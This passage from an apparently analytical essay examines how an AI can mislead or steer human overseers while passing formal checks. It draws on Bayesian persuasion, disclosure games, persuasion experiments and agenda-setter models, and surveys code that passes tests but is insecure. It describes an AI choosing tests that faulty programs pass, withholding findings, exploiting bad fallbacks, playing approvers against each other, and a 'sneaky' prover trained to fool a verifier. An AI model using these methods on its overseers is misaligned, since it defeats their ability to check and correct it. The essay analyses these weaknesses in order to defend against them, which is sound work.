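Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI can handle every mathematical text correctly. They imagine a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. The book then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if such an n exists, and for some equations it doesn't. For example, x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n.

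In such a case, they argue, a faithful translator should decline to translate, but Lean doesn't require this. Lean's library has a function that finds the smallest member of a set of natural numbers and returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

By the theorem, no algorithm can determine in every case whether n exists when the equations have at least nine unknowns besides n. This holds even for an algorithm that is given the answers to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops. A second theorem extends the construction to harder and harder definitions, without limit.

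The theorem applies to a translator that must always give an answer and must never be wrong. An AI could still translate most papers faithfully and admit when it can't tell. The theorem also doesn't prevent someone from comparing a particular paper with its Lean version. The example may not even show a problem with translation, since a translator could add the condition "if n exists" and leave the author to prove it. The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof have a simpler cause, since the AI only needed to pass Lean's check.

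### Steering a judge with true evidence

Suppose instead that every statement the AI makes is true. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether one person can still steer another who is perfectly rational and knows what the first person wants.

In an example from "Bayesian Persuasion", a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, while the judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50 percent likely. The prosecutor must report the result of his investigation honestly, but he decides which witnesses to call and which tests to run.

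Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 percent. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Anyone it points to is 50 percent likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

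No investigation can get the prosecutor more convictions than this. The judge's beliefs must average out to the 30 percent she started with, so she can be at least 50 percent certain of guilt in at most 0.3/0.5 = 60 percent of cases. If she required 90 percent certainty, he could get at most a third of the defendants convicted.

The evidence doesn't improve the judge's verdicts. She gets 70 out of 100 right, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

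An AI that decides which properties of a program to test can mislead people while reporting the results truthfully. If a company asks whether a program is ready to use, the AI can choose a test that every sound program passes but many faulty ones also pass. The AI could also influence the company's decision by choosing which programs to offer.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating would get the prosecutor more convictions from a rational judge. Real readers could do worse than the judge, because they may not know how the AI chose its tests, or may know but fail to take it into account.

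### Can a skeptical reader force out the rest?

One reply is that readers can draw conclusions from what a writer leaves out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) study sellers who must tell the truth but can leave some of it out.

Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The seller knows the number and can either prove it or stay silent. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect a quality of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would gain by proving it. The remaining sellers' products would then average 2, so sellers with a 3 would prove theirs, and then sellers with a 2. This process, which economists call unraveling, would leave only sellers with a 1 with no reason to prove their quality, so buyers would infer a quality of 1 from silence.

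By the same reasoning, if an AI could easily have measured a program's speed but doesn't report it, the user should assume that the program is slow.

This reasoning doesn't stop the prosecutor. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that letting him hide results wouldn't change the outcome, because the judge knows which investigation he ran and can interpret his silence. By being skeptical, she can get him to reveal what he knows, but she can't get him to reveal facts he chose not to find out.

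Unraveling also stops if some sellers have nothing to disclose. Suppose only half of the sellers know their product's quality, and buyers can't tell which half. Sellers with a 1 or 2 can then stay silent and pass for uninformed ones. Buyers will value a silent seller's product at about 2.6, so neither gains by disclosing. Similarly, an AI that doesn't mention security flaws may have found some, or may never have looked.

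To interpret an omission, a skeptical reader must also know what the sender wants. Buyers know that sellers want a high price, so they can assume that whatever a seller leaves out would lower it. If nobody knows an AI's motives, its users can't tell which omissions should worry them. There may not even be a complete list of what the AI could have disclosed.

People may not be skeptical enough when information is withheld. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, as theory predicts if readers are too trusting. Many readers were too trusting, unless they received repeated feedback on their guesses.

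### Do explanations make people rely on AI too much?

Explanations don't necessarily help people notice when an AI is wrong. In early experiments in 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI assistant about as accurate as they were, and in some cases it explained its recommendations. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. The same year, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested systems that made people think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. People relied less on wrong advice from these systems, but they liked the most effective designs least.

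In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that people relied more on a language model's answers, both correct and incorrect, when the model explained them. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested professional tutors and online workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong suggestion without an explanation, tutors made the wrong decision 66 percent of the time and online workers 75.5 percent. People who saw no suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions. Adding written reasons or highlighting parts of the text didn't remove the harm. Tutors did somewhat better than online workers, except when written reasons were the only explanation.

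These experiments looked at wrong answers. When a verifier has established that an answer is right, people may still be misled by unchecked claims about it, such as that a program is easy to maintain. Passing the check probably makes people trust the accompanying explanation more, but the experiments didn't test this.

### How AI persuades with facts

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models talked with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom about 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, and models told to present facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Telling models to appeal to moral values worked less well than telling them simply to be persuasive, and tailoring arguments to the individual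 added less than half a point.

The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81 percent accurate. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. For one version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent when the model was told to use facts. In the most persuasive setup, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30 percent were inaccurate.

However, persuasion depended on the number of claims, and their falsehood doesn't seem to have contributed. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes similar experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, where AI systems also moved voters by presenting relevant facts. Checking every claim an AI makes would therefore protect people from false beliefs, but might leave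 much of the AI's persuasive power intact.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with skilled people across 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more.

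The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

People were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

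Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would not help someone who had to decide the same day whether to install a program. However, the participants were paid volunteers discussing politics with a stranger, and an engineer reading about a program in her own field may be harder to sway.

### Training AI to be easy to check

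Some researchers try to train AI systems to write answers that people can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a small verifier model learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect ones that fool it. Over repeated rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

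The training also made human readers working under time pressure better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The method can therefore make an honest system's solutions clearer, but a reader must still know which kind of system wrote them. It also rewards the sneaky prover only for wrong solutions, and would count a correct solution with a misleading emphasis as a success for the helpful prover.

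Making answers easier to check can also make them less accurate, an effect known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a system in which one model solves the problem and a separately trained "translator" rewrites the solution to make it easier to check. This approach made the solutions more legible without reducing accuracy, although the researchers had not yet measured the improvement with human readers.

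### What to do with the explanation

The simplest protection is to discard everything that the verifier didn't check. This loses little when people only want to know whether a theorem is true. Somebody can write the title and summary from the formal statement, which experts need to read anyway.

When people need an explanation, a separate party can write it from the checked proof or program without seeing the generator's own account. The generator then can't choose what the explanation emphasizes, though it still chose the proof or program being explained. The separate party may also make mistakes or have its own motives.

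The asker can also decide in advance which tests to run and what every answer must report, such as a program's running time and the files it opens. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that major medical journals similarly require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. With a fixed list, the AI no longer designs the investigation, and a missing entry is easy to notice.

If the generator must explain its own work, a strict length limit should help, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI was less persuasive when they limited its speed and length. Warnings may help too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested short notices that an AI may present information selectively. A more specific version also told people which side the AI was instructed to argue for, but nobody could write that warning for an AI whose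 aims are unknown.

Discarding the explanation can lose useful information, even when the generator isn't trusted. An honest generator may have noticed a fault that the specification doesn't cover, and its comments may be the only place where it mentions the problem.

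## What power has a proposer whose offers can only be accepted or rejected?

A user who ignores the explanation must still decide what to do with the answer. If the only options are to use it or do without, the generator's power depends on how badly off the user would be without it. Economists and political scientists worked this out for school boards and legislatures decades before anyone applied it to AI.

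### Take it or leave it

When two candidates compete over the size of a public budget, both have reason to promise what the median voter wants, which is a budget that half of the other voters find too large and half find too small. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, pointed out that many public decisions lack this competition. A school board or agency, which they call the setter, proposes a budget, and voters can only approve or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The law usually determines the fallback, so the setter can't change it.

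Suppose a single voter decides whether to accept a proposed budget. She wants a budget of 50, and she dislikes a budget more the further it is from 50 in either direction. If rejection leaves 30, which is 20 too low, she will accept anything up to 70, which is 20 too high, so a setter who wants as much money as possible proposes 70. In general, if her ideal budget is m and the fallback q is below it, the setter can get 2m − q.

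| Budget if she rejects | Budgets she accepts | What the setter gets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 to 90 | 90 |
| 30 | 30 to 70 | 70 |
| 50 | only 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 to 60 | 60 |

Her veto guarantees only that she does no worse than the fallback, so it protects her less as the fallback gets worse. If rejection leaves 10, she can end up with 90, which she likes no better than 10. The formula gives the most a setter can take, and a setter who wanted only 60 would propose 60.

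Romer and Rosenthal conclude that voters can be better off if the setter may spend some money without asking them. In the example, the voter ends up with a budget of 100 when the fallback is no budget. If the board could spend 30 without a vote, the most it could get her to approve would be 70.

They also describe a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, if a new bridge is worth building, its best size doesn't depend on the condition of the old one. But the worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a bridge so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one.

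The model assumes that the setter knows what voters want and makes a single offer. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023) argue that both assumptions should be relaxed in many applications. Rosenthal himself wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics.

### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school districts provided a good test. Each district could spend a certain amount every year without a vote. That amount depended on the district's spending in 1916, so no school board could influence it decades later. A board needed voters' approval to spend more, and some districts' schools closed for several months because voters refused.

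Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analyzed votes in 111 school districts in 1971. They estimated that a district needed a fallback of about $211 per student to keep its schools open. After adjusting for income, taxes and family size, they estimated that boards proposed about 14 percent more where voters saw the fallback as just below that level than where voters saw it as just above.

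Voters also misjudged the fallback by behaving as if state aid, which averaged about $229 per student, didn't exist. With that aid counted, the fallback in nearly every district would have been enough to keep the schools open. Much of the boards' leverage therefore came from a threat that was weaker than voters thought.

Rejecting a proposal rarely produced a much better one. In the 42 districts where voters rejected the first budget, the board proposed the same amount again in 16, asked for more in three, and cut the proposal by more than 2 percent in only ten. Even so, 25 of the 42 approved the second proposal. Ladha and colleagues suggest that people who feared a school closure may have been more likely to vote the second time. They cite a Michigan district where voters passed a budget identical to the one they had rejected, after more women with school-age children turned out.

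A later change in Oregon's rules allowed a more direct test. From 1987 through 1990, a "safety net" made the fallback at least as large as the previous year's budget. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) found that the safety net sharply limited boards' ability to use the fallback as a threat.

Romer and Rosenthal worked on both studies, but a separate one, *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, reached a similar conclusion about large districts. It found that between 1981 and 1986, large Oregon districts used low fallbacks and implicit threats of closure to get more money than voters wanted to spend. But a proposer who could exploit a bad fallback doesn't always do so, since small districts tend to propose budgets closer to what the median voter wants, according to *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*.

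### Leading a majority step by step

A setter who can propose several changes in a row may do even better. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each own $33 of a $99 fund. A treasurer proposes new ways to divide it, the three owners accept or reject each one by majority vote, and the treasurer keeps whatever they don't get.

1. The treasurer proposes $34 for Ann, $34 for Bob and nothing for Carol. Ann and Bob each gain a dollar, so it passes.
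2. Next comes $35 for Ann, nothing for Bob and $1 for Carol. Ann and Carol vote for it.
3. The last proposal is nothing for Ann, $1 for Bob and $2 for Carol. Bob and Carol vote for it.

The treasurer now has $96. A majority approved every step, yet all three voters are much worse off than at the start.

In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) proved that when a decision has two or more dimensions, such as spending on schools and spending on roads, a setter can almost always find a series of majority votes that leads from any policy to any other. He extended the result to a much wider range of preferences in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979).

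*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists what this requires. The setter must know everyone's preferences and be free to choose the proposals, their number and their order. In each vote, voters must choose the option they prefer, however slightly, without considering later votes. There must also be no policy that beats or ties every other, a condition that almost always holds when policies differ along several dimensions.

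Changing these conditions can protect voters. If Ann and Bob knew all three proposals in advance and looked ahead, they would accept the first and reject the second, and the treasurer would get only $31. British and American parliamentary rules normally put the existing policy to the vote last, so the winning proposal must beat it. This rule would also limit the treasurer to $31 in the example.

Feld and colleagues assume that each voter prefers policies closer to a personal ideal. They draw every line that has no more than half of these ideals on either side. The smallest circle that touches all the lines is called the yolk. One vote can move policy away from the yolk's center by at most twice the yolk's radius. Leading voters to an extreme policy can therefore take an impractically long series of votes if the yolk is small, which Feld and colleagues expect is usually the case.

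A limit on the size of each change slows the setter further. With a yolk of radius 1 and a limit of 6 on each change, a setter who starts at distance 2 from the center can move 2 units further out in one vote, but one who starts at distance 30 can move only 0.2 units.

But foresight alone may not be enough to protect voters. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a setter who waits for the result of each vote before making the next proposal. Even when voters look ahead, this setter gets its favorite outcome in many situations, including the division of money, whatever the original fallback. In the example, Carol would accept very little now if she expected a "no" vote to leave her with nothing in the next round. Voters therefore benefit from having the proposals fixed in advance as well as from thinking ahead.

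### Who really decides?

So far, voters have understood each proposal. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) consider a boss who may not understand the proposals. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

In their model, a subordinate looks for a project and the boss can overrule him. The boss learns enough to choose for herself with probability E, and the subordinate learns enough to recommend something with probability e. Her favorite project is worth B to her, while his favorite is worth αB to her on average, with α between 0 and 1. Before subtracting the cost of her own research, she can expect

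E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB.

Suppose E is 0.1, e is 0.9 and α is 0.5. She can expect about 0.5B if she approves his recommendation whenever she is uninformed, but only 0.1B if she refuses. She therefore approves, and his choice prevails 81 percent of the time even though she has the right to reject it. Picking a project at random wouldn't help, because some of the others would be very bad for her.

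A subordinate has more real authority when his boss is overworked or facing an urgent deadline, because she has less time to investigate. She also has less reason to investigate if he usually recommends something useful. This seems likely to apply to AI, since users have less reason to study a problem themselves when the system is more capable.

It makes sense for the boss to approve a subordinate's proposals only if she has reason to believe they are good for her on average. Aghion and Tirole note that if one kind of project would harm her, she can refuse to approve a proposal until he proves it isn't of that kind. A verifier provides similar protection, but only for the property it checks.

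*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI in business. A system that proposes the options and describes the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still sign off on every decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that human approval means something only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for more checks and actually refuse. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which people keep a veto they can never use effectively.

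Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding tool approved 97 percent of requests to run a command. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But the company also showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command while they used the tool, and only 13.6 percent rejected it. Testers rejected about 17 percent of such commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

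An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and Anthropic used this result to justify relying on automated review by default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Users did reject 39 percent of the plans the tool presented for approval, which suggests people may give more thought to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

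### From voters to verifiers

Of these economists and political scientists, only Park was writing about AI, so the comparison with a verifier is our own. A verifier is easier to satisfy than Romer and Rosenthal's voter, because it accepts every member of the valid set, while she accepts only budgets she likes at least as much as the fallback. The fallback matters when a person decides whether to use the verified answer.

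Suppose a hospital's scheduling program has failed and its staff are booking operations on paper. An AI offers a new program, with a proof that it never books two operations in the same room at once. The program also gives one surgeon's patients the best times. The hospital might notice this and still accept the program, because refusing means going back to paper. If the old program still worked, the hospital could refuse the new one and keep using the old one.

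If nobody at the hospital notices the favoritism, the AI can get its way without a bad fallback, because the people approving the program lack the information to object. The AI can also benefit if they think the fallback is worse than it is. Oregon's voters overestimated the harm of saying no, and an AI that describes the alternatives could persuade the hospital's approvers to make the same mistake.

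Relying on an AI can also make the fallback worse over time, even without any sabotage. If the hospital stops maintaining the old program and its staff forget how to schedule by hand, each later offer becomes harder to refuse.

A single person with consistent preferences can't be led in circles like Ann, Bob and Carol, because she accepts only changes that leave her at least as well off. A verifier that tests each updated program separately doesn't compare it with the current version, so the generator can replace any valid program with any other in a single update. The hospital could require each update to be no worse than the current version on a list of measures, such as average waiting time. But this would protect only the listed qualities, and it would block an update that made one slightly worse and another much better.

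If several departments decide by majority vote, the AI may be able to play them off against each other. Requiring all of them to agree would prevent this. Under that rule, Carol would have blocked the treasurer's first proposal. But any one department could then also block a useful change.

### What would weaken the proposer?

A right to amend proposals is the most direct remedy. The voter who wants 50 could change the proposed 70 to 50. A hospital could edit the program and run the verifier again to check that the edit hadn't broken anything. However, somebody other than the generator must understand the program well enough to change it. In a group, amendments can also prevent a decision, since there may be no proposal that beats all the others. Romer and Rosenthal note that a setter with sole control of the agenda always produces a decision.

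Improving the fallback worked in Oregon, and it doesn't require users to understand the AI's proposal. In the worked example, each unit added to the fallback reduces what the setter can get by one unit, until the fallback reaches 50. A fallback above 50 leaves the voter with more spending than she wants. For software, this remedy means paying to keep an older system and the people who can run it.

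A rule that sounds strict can strengthen the proposer by worsening what happens if the offer is rejected. Romer and Rosenthal discuss proposals to end government programs automatically unless Congress renews them. They warn that this could strengthen the agencies, since Congress would have to accept an agency's budget or lose a program it wanted to keep. Similarly, a company that shuts down its old software before approving the AI's replacement must accept the replacement or go without.

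Competing proposers can help, depending on what they want. Suppose two setters both want the largest possible budget. If each also wants its own proposal to win, they will undercut each other until one offers 50. If they care only about the size of the budget, neither gains by offering less than 70. Two copies of the same AI may be more like the second pair, and even different systems may share the same mistakes. Competition also takes more resources and requires someone who can judge which proposal is better. Lupia (1992) considers how poorly informed voters can use endorsements from people they trust. An independent reviewer could provide such endorsements here.

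Users can also demand a menu instead of a single proposal. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020) show in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* that a proposer sometimes offers one voluntarily. A proposer that doesn't know what the other side wants may do better by offering a range, because a single offer may be rejected. Under some conditions it offers everything between the fallback and its own ideal, which takes away most of its bargaining power. Users may therefore gain by not telling an AI the least they would accept, though the AI would then know less about what they need.

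A menu gives no protection if one generator writes all of it and can leave out any option. If the choices are 70, 80 and 90, the voter picks 70, just as she would have accepted 70 on its own. Three scheduling programs that all favor the same surgeon leave the hospital no better off than one. A menu helps if the rules require it to include options the generator would otherwise omit, or if somebody else supplies some of them. Users must then spend time comparing the options and know enough about the unchecked qualities to choose well.

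Finally, people can write down all their questions before they see any answers. The generator then can't use one answer to influence the next question, much as the treasurer can't adapt to each vote when the agenda is fixed. But researchers often learn what to ask from the last answer, so a fixed list could make an AI much less useful. The generator could still choose among the valid answers to each question, or withhold some answers to influence the next list.

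## Do unchecked qualities get worse when nobody is cheating?

The school boards and the treasurer wanted something from the people who voted on their proposals, but a generator can return worse answers even if it has no goals.

Suppose the hospital's AI has no hidden aims. It finds 100 schedules that never double-book a room and returns the one that ends the day earliest. That schedule probably has short gaps between operations, so one late surgeon delays everyone after her. Choosing the earliest finish favors fragile schedules, even though nobody intended it to.

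Unchecked qualities can get worse through ordinary optimization, with no intent to cause harm. This is called *drift*. It happens when many answers pass the check, something favors the more convenient ones, and convenience conflicts with a quality that nobody checks. An answer can be convenient because it is fast, cheap or easy to produce. Convenient answers can be favored when a system compares finished answers, as here, or during training, which makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned a reward before.

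### How far does quality fall?

Let C be a schedule's convenience and Q its unchecked quality, here how well it copes with delays. Measure both in standard deviations from the average valid schedule. If both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and their correlation is ρ, schedules with convenience C have an average quality of

ρ × C.

The most convenient of 100 schedules is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in convenience. If ρ is −0.5, its quality is on average about 1.25 standard deviations below the mean, which is worse than roughly 89 percent of valid schedules. The chosen schedule's quality is more than two standard deviations below the mean about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for a schedule picked at random.

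| Correlation between convenience and quality | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.77 | −1.25 | −1.93 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.5 | +0.77 | +1.25 | +1.93 |

Quality stays the same on average if there is no correlation and improves if the correlation is positive. For example, picking the shortest program might improve readability if short programs were easier to read.

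An adversary would directly choose the schedule with the lowest quality, which would be about 2.5 standard deviations below average. In this model, drift does half as much damage as the adversary when the correlation is −0.5, and less when the correlation is weaker. But real qualities may not follow a bell curve at the extremes, and some structures become far more sensitive to small flaws as engineers make them lighter.

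Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reports a similar pattern in AI-written code. One method generated several candidate programs and picked one using a ranking that gave weight to a static analyzer, a tool that looks for faults in code without running it. With both versions of Google's Gemma model that Kadam tested, the chosen programs passed fewer hidden tests as the number of candidates grew.

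### A circuit that depended on its chip

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used simulated evolution to design a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. The circuit occupied a small corner of a chip whose connections software can rearrange. A program tried 50 random arrangements on the real chip, scored how well each one separated the tones, and made the next generation by combining and slightly altering the best. After a few thousand generations, the circuit could tell the tones apart very well.

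Thompson could not fully explain how the circuit worked. Some parts had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he disabled them. They apparently acted through physical effects that digital designers normally ignore. The circuit also worked less well on another part of the same chip and at temperatures outside the range in which it had evolved.

The score measured only how a circuit performed on one part of one chip, so relying on that part's peculiarities didn't lower a design's score. To make circuits more robust, Thompson later evolved them on several chips at once, under different conditions, which made tolerance of those conditions part of the test.

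### Equal scores, different behavior

In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, described a similar problem in machine learning, which they called underspecification. A training method can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently in use.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on images that were pixelated or had altered contrast. Models for detecting eye disease likewise differed more on pictures from a type of camera missing from their training data.

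This shows that many different models can get the same test score. It isn't drift, because the model that came out was a matter of chance and nothing favored the fragile ones. Drift begins when the choice depends on something other than chance, such as the cost of running the model.

### Working code that is insecure

Tests that check whether a program works rarely check whether it is secure. Kadam's review of 628 studies describes BaxBench, a benchmark in which AI models write the server side of web applications. Attacks succeeded on about half of each model's correct programs.

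Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from 186 features of real software that human programmers had first written insecurely and later fixed. They removed each feature and asked an AI agent to write it again, with a general reminder about security but no hint of the particular weakness. The agent that did best on functional tests, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57 percent of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8 percent.

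One of its failures came from a task to write a password check for Django, a popular framework for building websites. The agent's version returns immediately if an account has no usable password. The secure version runs a dummy check first, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. Both versions give the same answer, and the agent's shortcut is simpler and faster, but it lets an attacker find out which usernames exist by timing the responses.

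These figures show that working code is often insecure, but not that optimization made it so. Human programmers also got every one of these features wrong at first. A better test for drift is whether security falls as models get better at writing working code.

Some evidence suggests that unchecked qualities can get worse even without cheating. In one setup, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many tasks in the SusVibes benchmark as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on tasks that all the tested models could solve, 21 percent of its solutions were secure, compared with 30 percent for the older model. In April 2026 Endor Labs, a security company that runs its own version of the benchmark, reported that one agent wrote working code for 84.4 percent of tasks and secure code for 7.8 percent.

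More recent results are better. Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, reports the same company's tests of two OpenAI models:

| Model | Working code | Working and secure code | Share of working code that was secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |

Endor Labs has revised its scoring since April, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier ones. But the two models took the same test, and the newer one did better on both measures. Kadam also found that security and maintainability (how easily people can change the code later) rose with capability across thirteen current models, while efficiency did not. One possible reason is that AI companies now train and test their models for security. If so, security is no longer an unchecked quality.

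Security still conflicts with getting code to work, at least for some models. When Zhao and colleagues told the Claude agent which type of weakness to avoid, the share of tasks with secure code rose from 11.8 to 15.1 percent, but the share with working code fell from 57 to 55.4 percent. When the agent had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, the share with working code fell to 50 percent.

### Would the project accept the code?

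Software maintainers usually review a change before merging it into their project. They look for qualities that tests miss, such as clear code and good documentation.

*Research Update* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes an agent that attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects. Its code passed the human-written tests 38 percent of the time. METR then examined 15 of the changes by hand and found none could be merged as written. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and METR estimated that these needed another 26 minutes of work on average. The tasks had taken human programmers 1.3 hours on average.

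Poor documentation, formatting and test coverage were about as common in the four changes that passed as in the eleven that failed. This looks like the zero-correlation case, in which passing the tests has no effect on the other qualities, though four changes are too few to be sure.

METR followed this with a larger review in 2026. Four maintainers from three projects judged 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. The maintainers were strict, accepting only 68 percent of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had merged. Even after adjusting for this, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Test scores seemed to be rising faster than acceptance rates, as you would expect from drift, but the evidence for that was weak. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after a review, as human programmers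 normally do.

Two code changes can behave identically and still differ in quality. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which all of a program's warnings had to go through one new function. When a warning was several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same text either way. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings would go to the file.

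Lu and colleagues work at Cognition, which sells AI coding tools, and FrontierCode is the company's own benchmark. The benchmark gives a code change no points if it fails any requirement that the project's maintainers consider essential. In June 2026 the best model scored 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks and 13.4 percent on the 50 hardest. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

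Small faults can also build up as a program grows. Kadam cites a study of software projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. Development sped up for a while, but the code became more complex, and analyzer warnings rose and stayed higher. In another benchmark Kadam describes, agents repeatedly extended their own programs, which usually became wordier and less well organized. Asking the agents for good code made the programs better at the start but didn't slow their decline.

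### When a useless program passes

A weak enough specification can fail to check even whether a program does its job. Necula's function, for example, should add up a list but can pass by always returning zero. That program is also the easiest to write and the fastest to run, so a system that looks for the quickest way to pass may well find it.

In 2024 Pranjal Aggarwal, Bryan Parno and Sean Welleck introduced AlphaVerus, a system that writes programs with machine-checked proofs and uses its successes as examples for later attempts. Useless programs that passed the check could therefore serve as examples for more useless programs. To prevent this, a model tries to satisfy each specification with a trivial program, and the system discards the specification if the model succeeds.

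Tests can have the same weakness if the system that writes them shares the generator's mistake. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted a misleading sentence into programming tasks without changing what the programs had to do. After reading the sentence, a model wrote 64 programs for each task and the tests that a selector used to choose among them.

With the largest open model on one benchmark, the share of chosen programs that were correct fell from about 86 to 72 percent. At least one of the 64 programs was correct for 84 percent of the tasks, but the model now wrote fewer tests that could expose the mistake. When the researchers removed the sentence from only the instructions for writing tests, the selector missed fewer correct programs. The models were small and fairly old, but a more capable system could also base its tests on its own misunderstanding.

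### Reasoning that nobody grades

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often train them by rewarding correct final answers, which a program can check. The program doesn't check the reasoning, though people may want to read it to see how the model reached its answer.

Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that training for correct answers to school math problems could make the written solutions harder to follow. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of training on 40 tasks, using a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and measured two qualities of its reasoning.

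The first was whether the model's answer depended on it. The researchers cut the reasoning off after its first k tokens (words or parts of words) and made the model answer immediately. If pₖ is the probability of the model's original answer at that point, and p_T is its probability after all T tokens, the score is

(1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where the sum runs over every cutoff from 1 to T. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A score near zero means that the model had effectively settled on its answer before it began to reason.

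The second was whether the reasoning was enough for another model to reach an answer. The researchers deleted the answer from the reasoning and asked the other model to guess it, once with the original question and once without. If both guesses agreed, the reasoning counted as sufficient.

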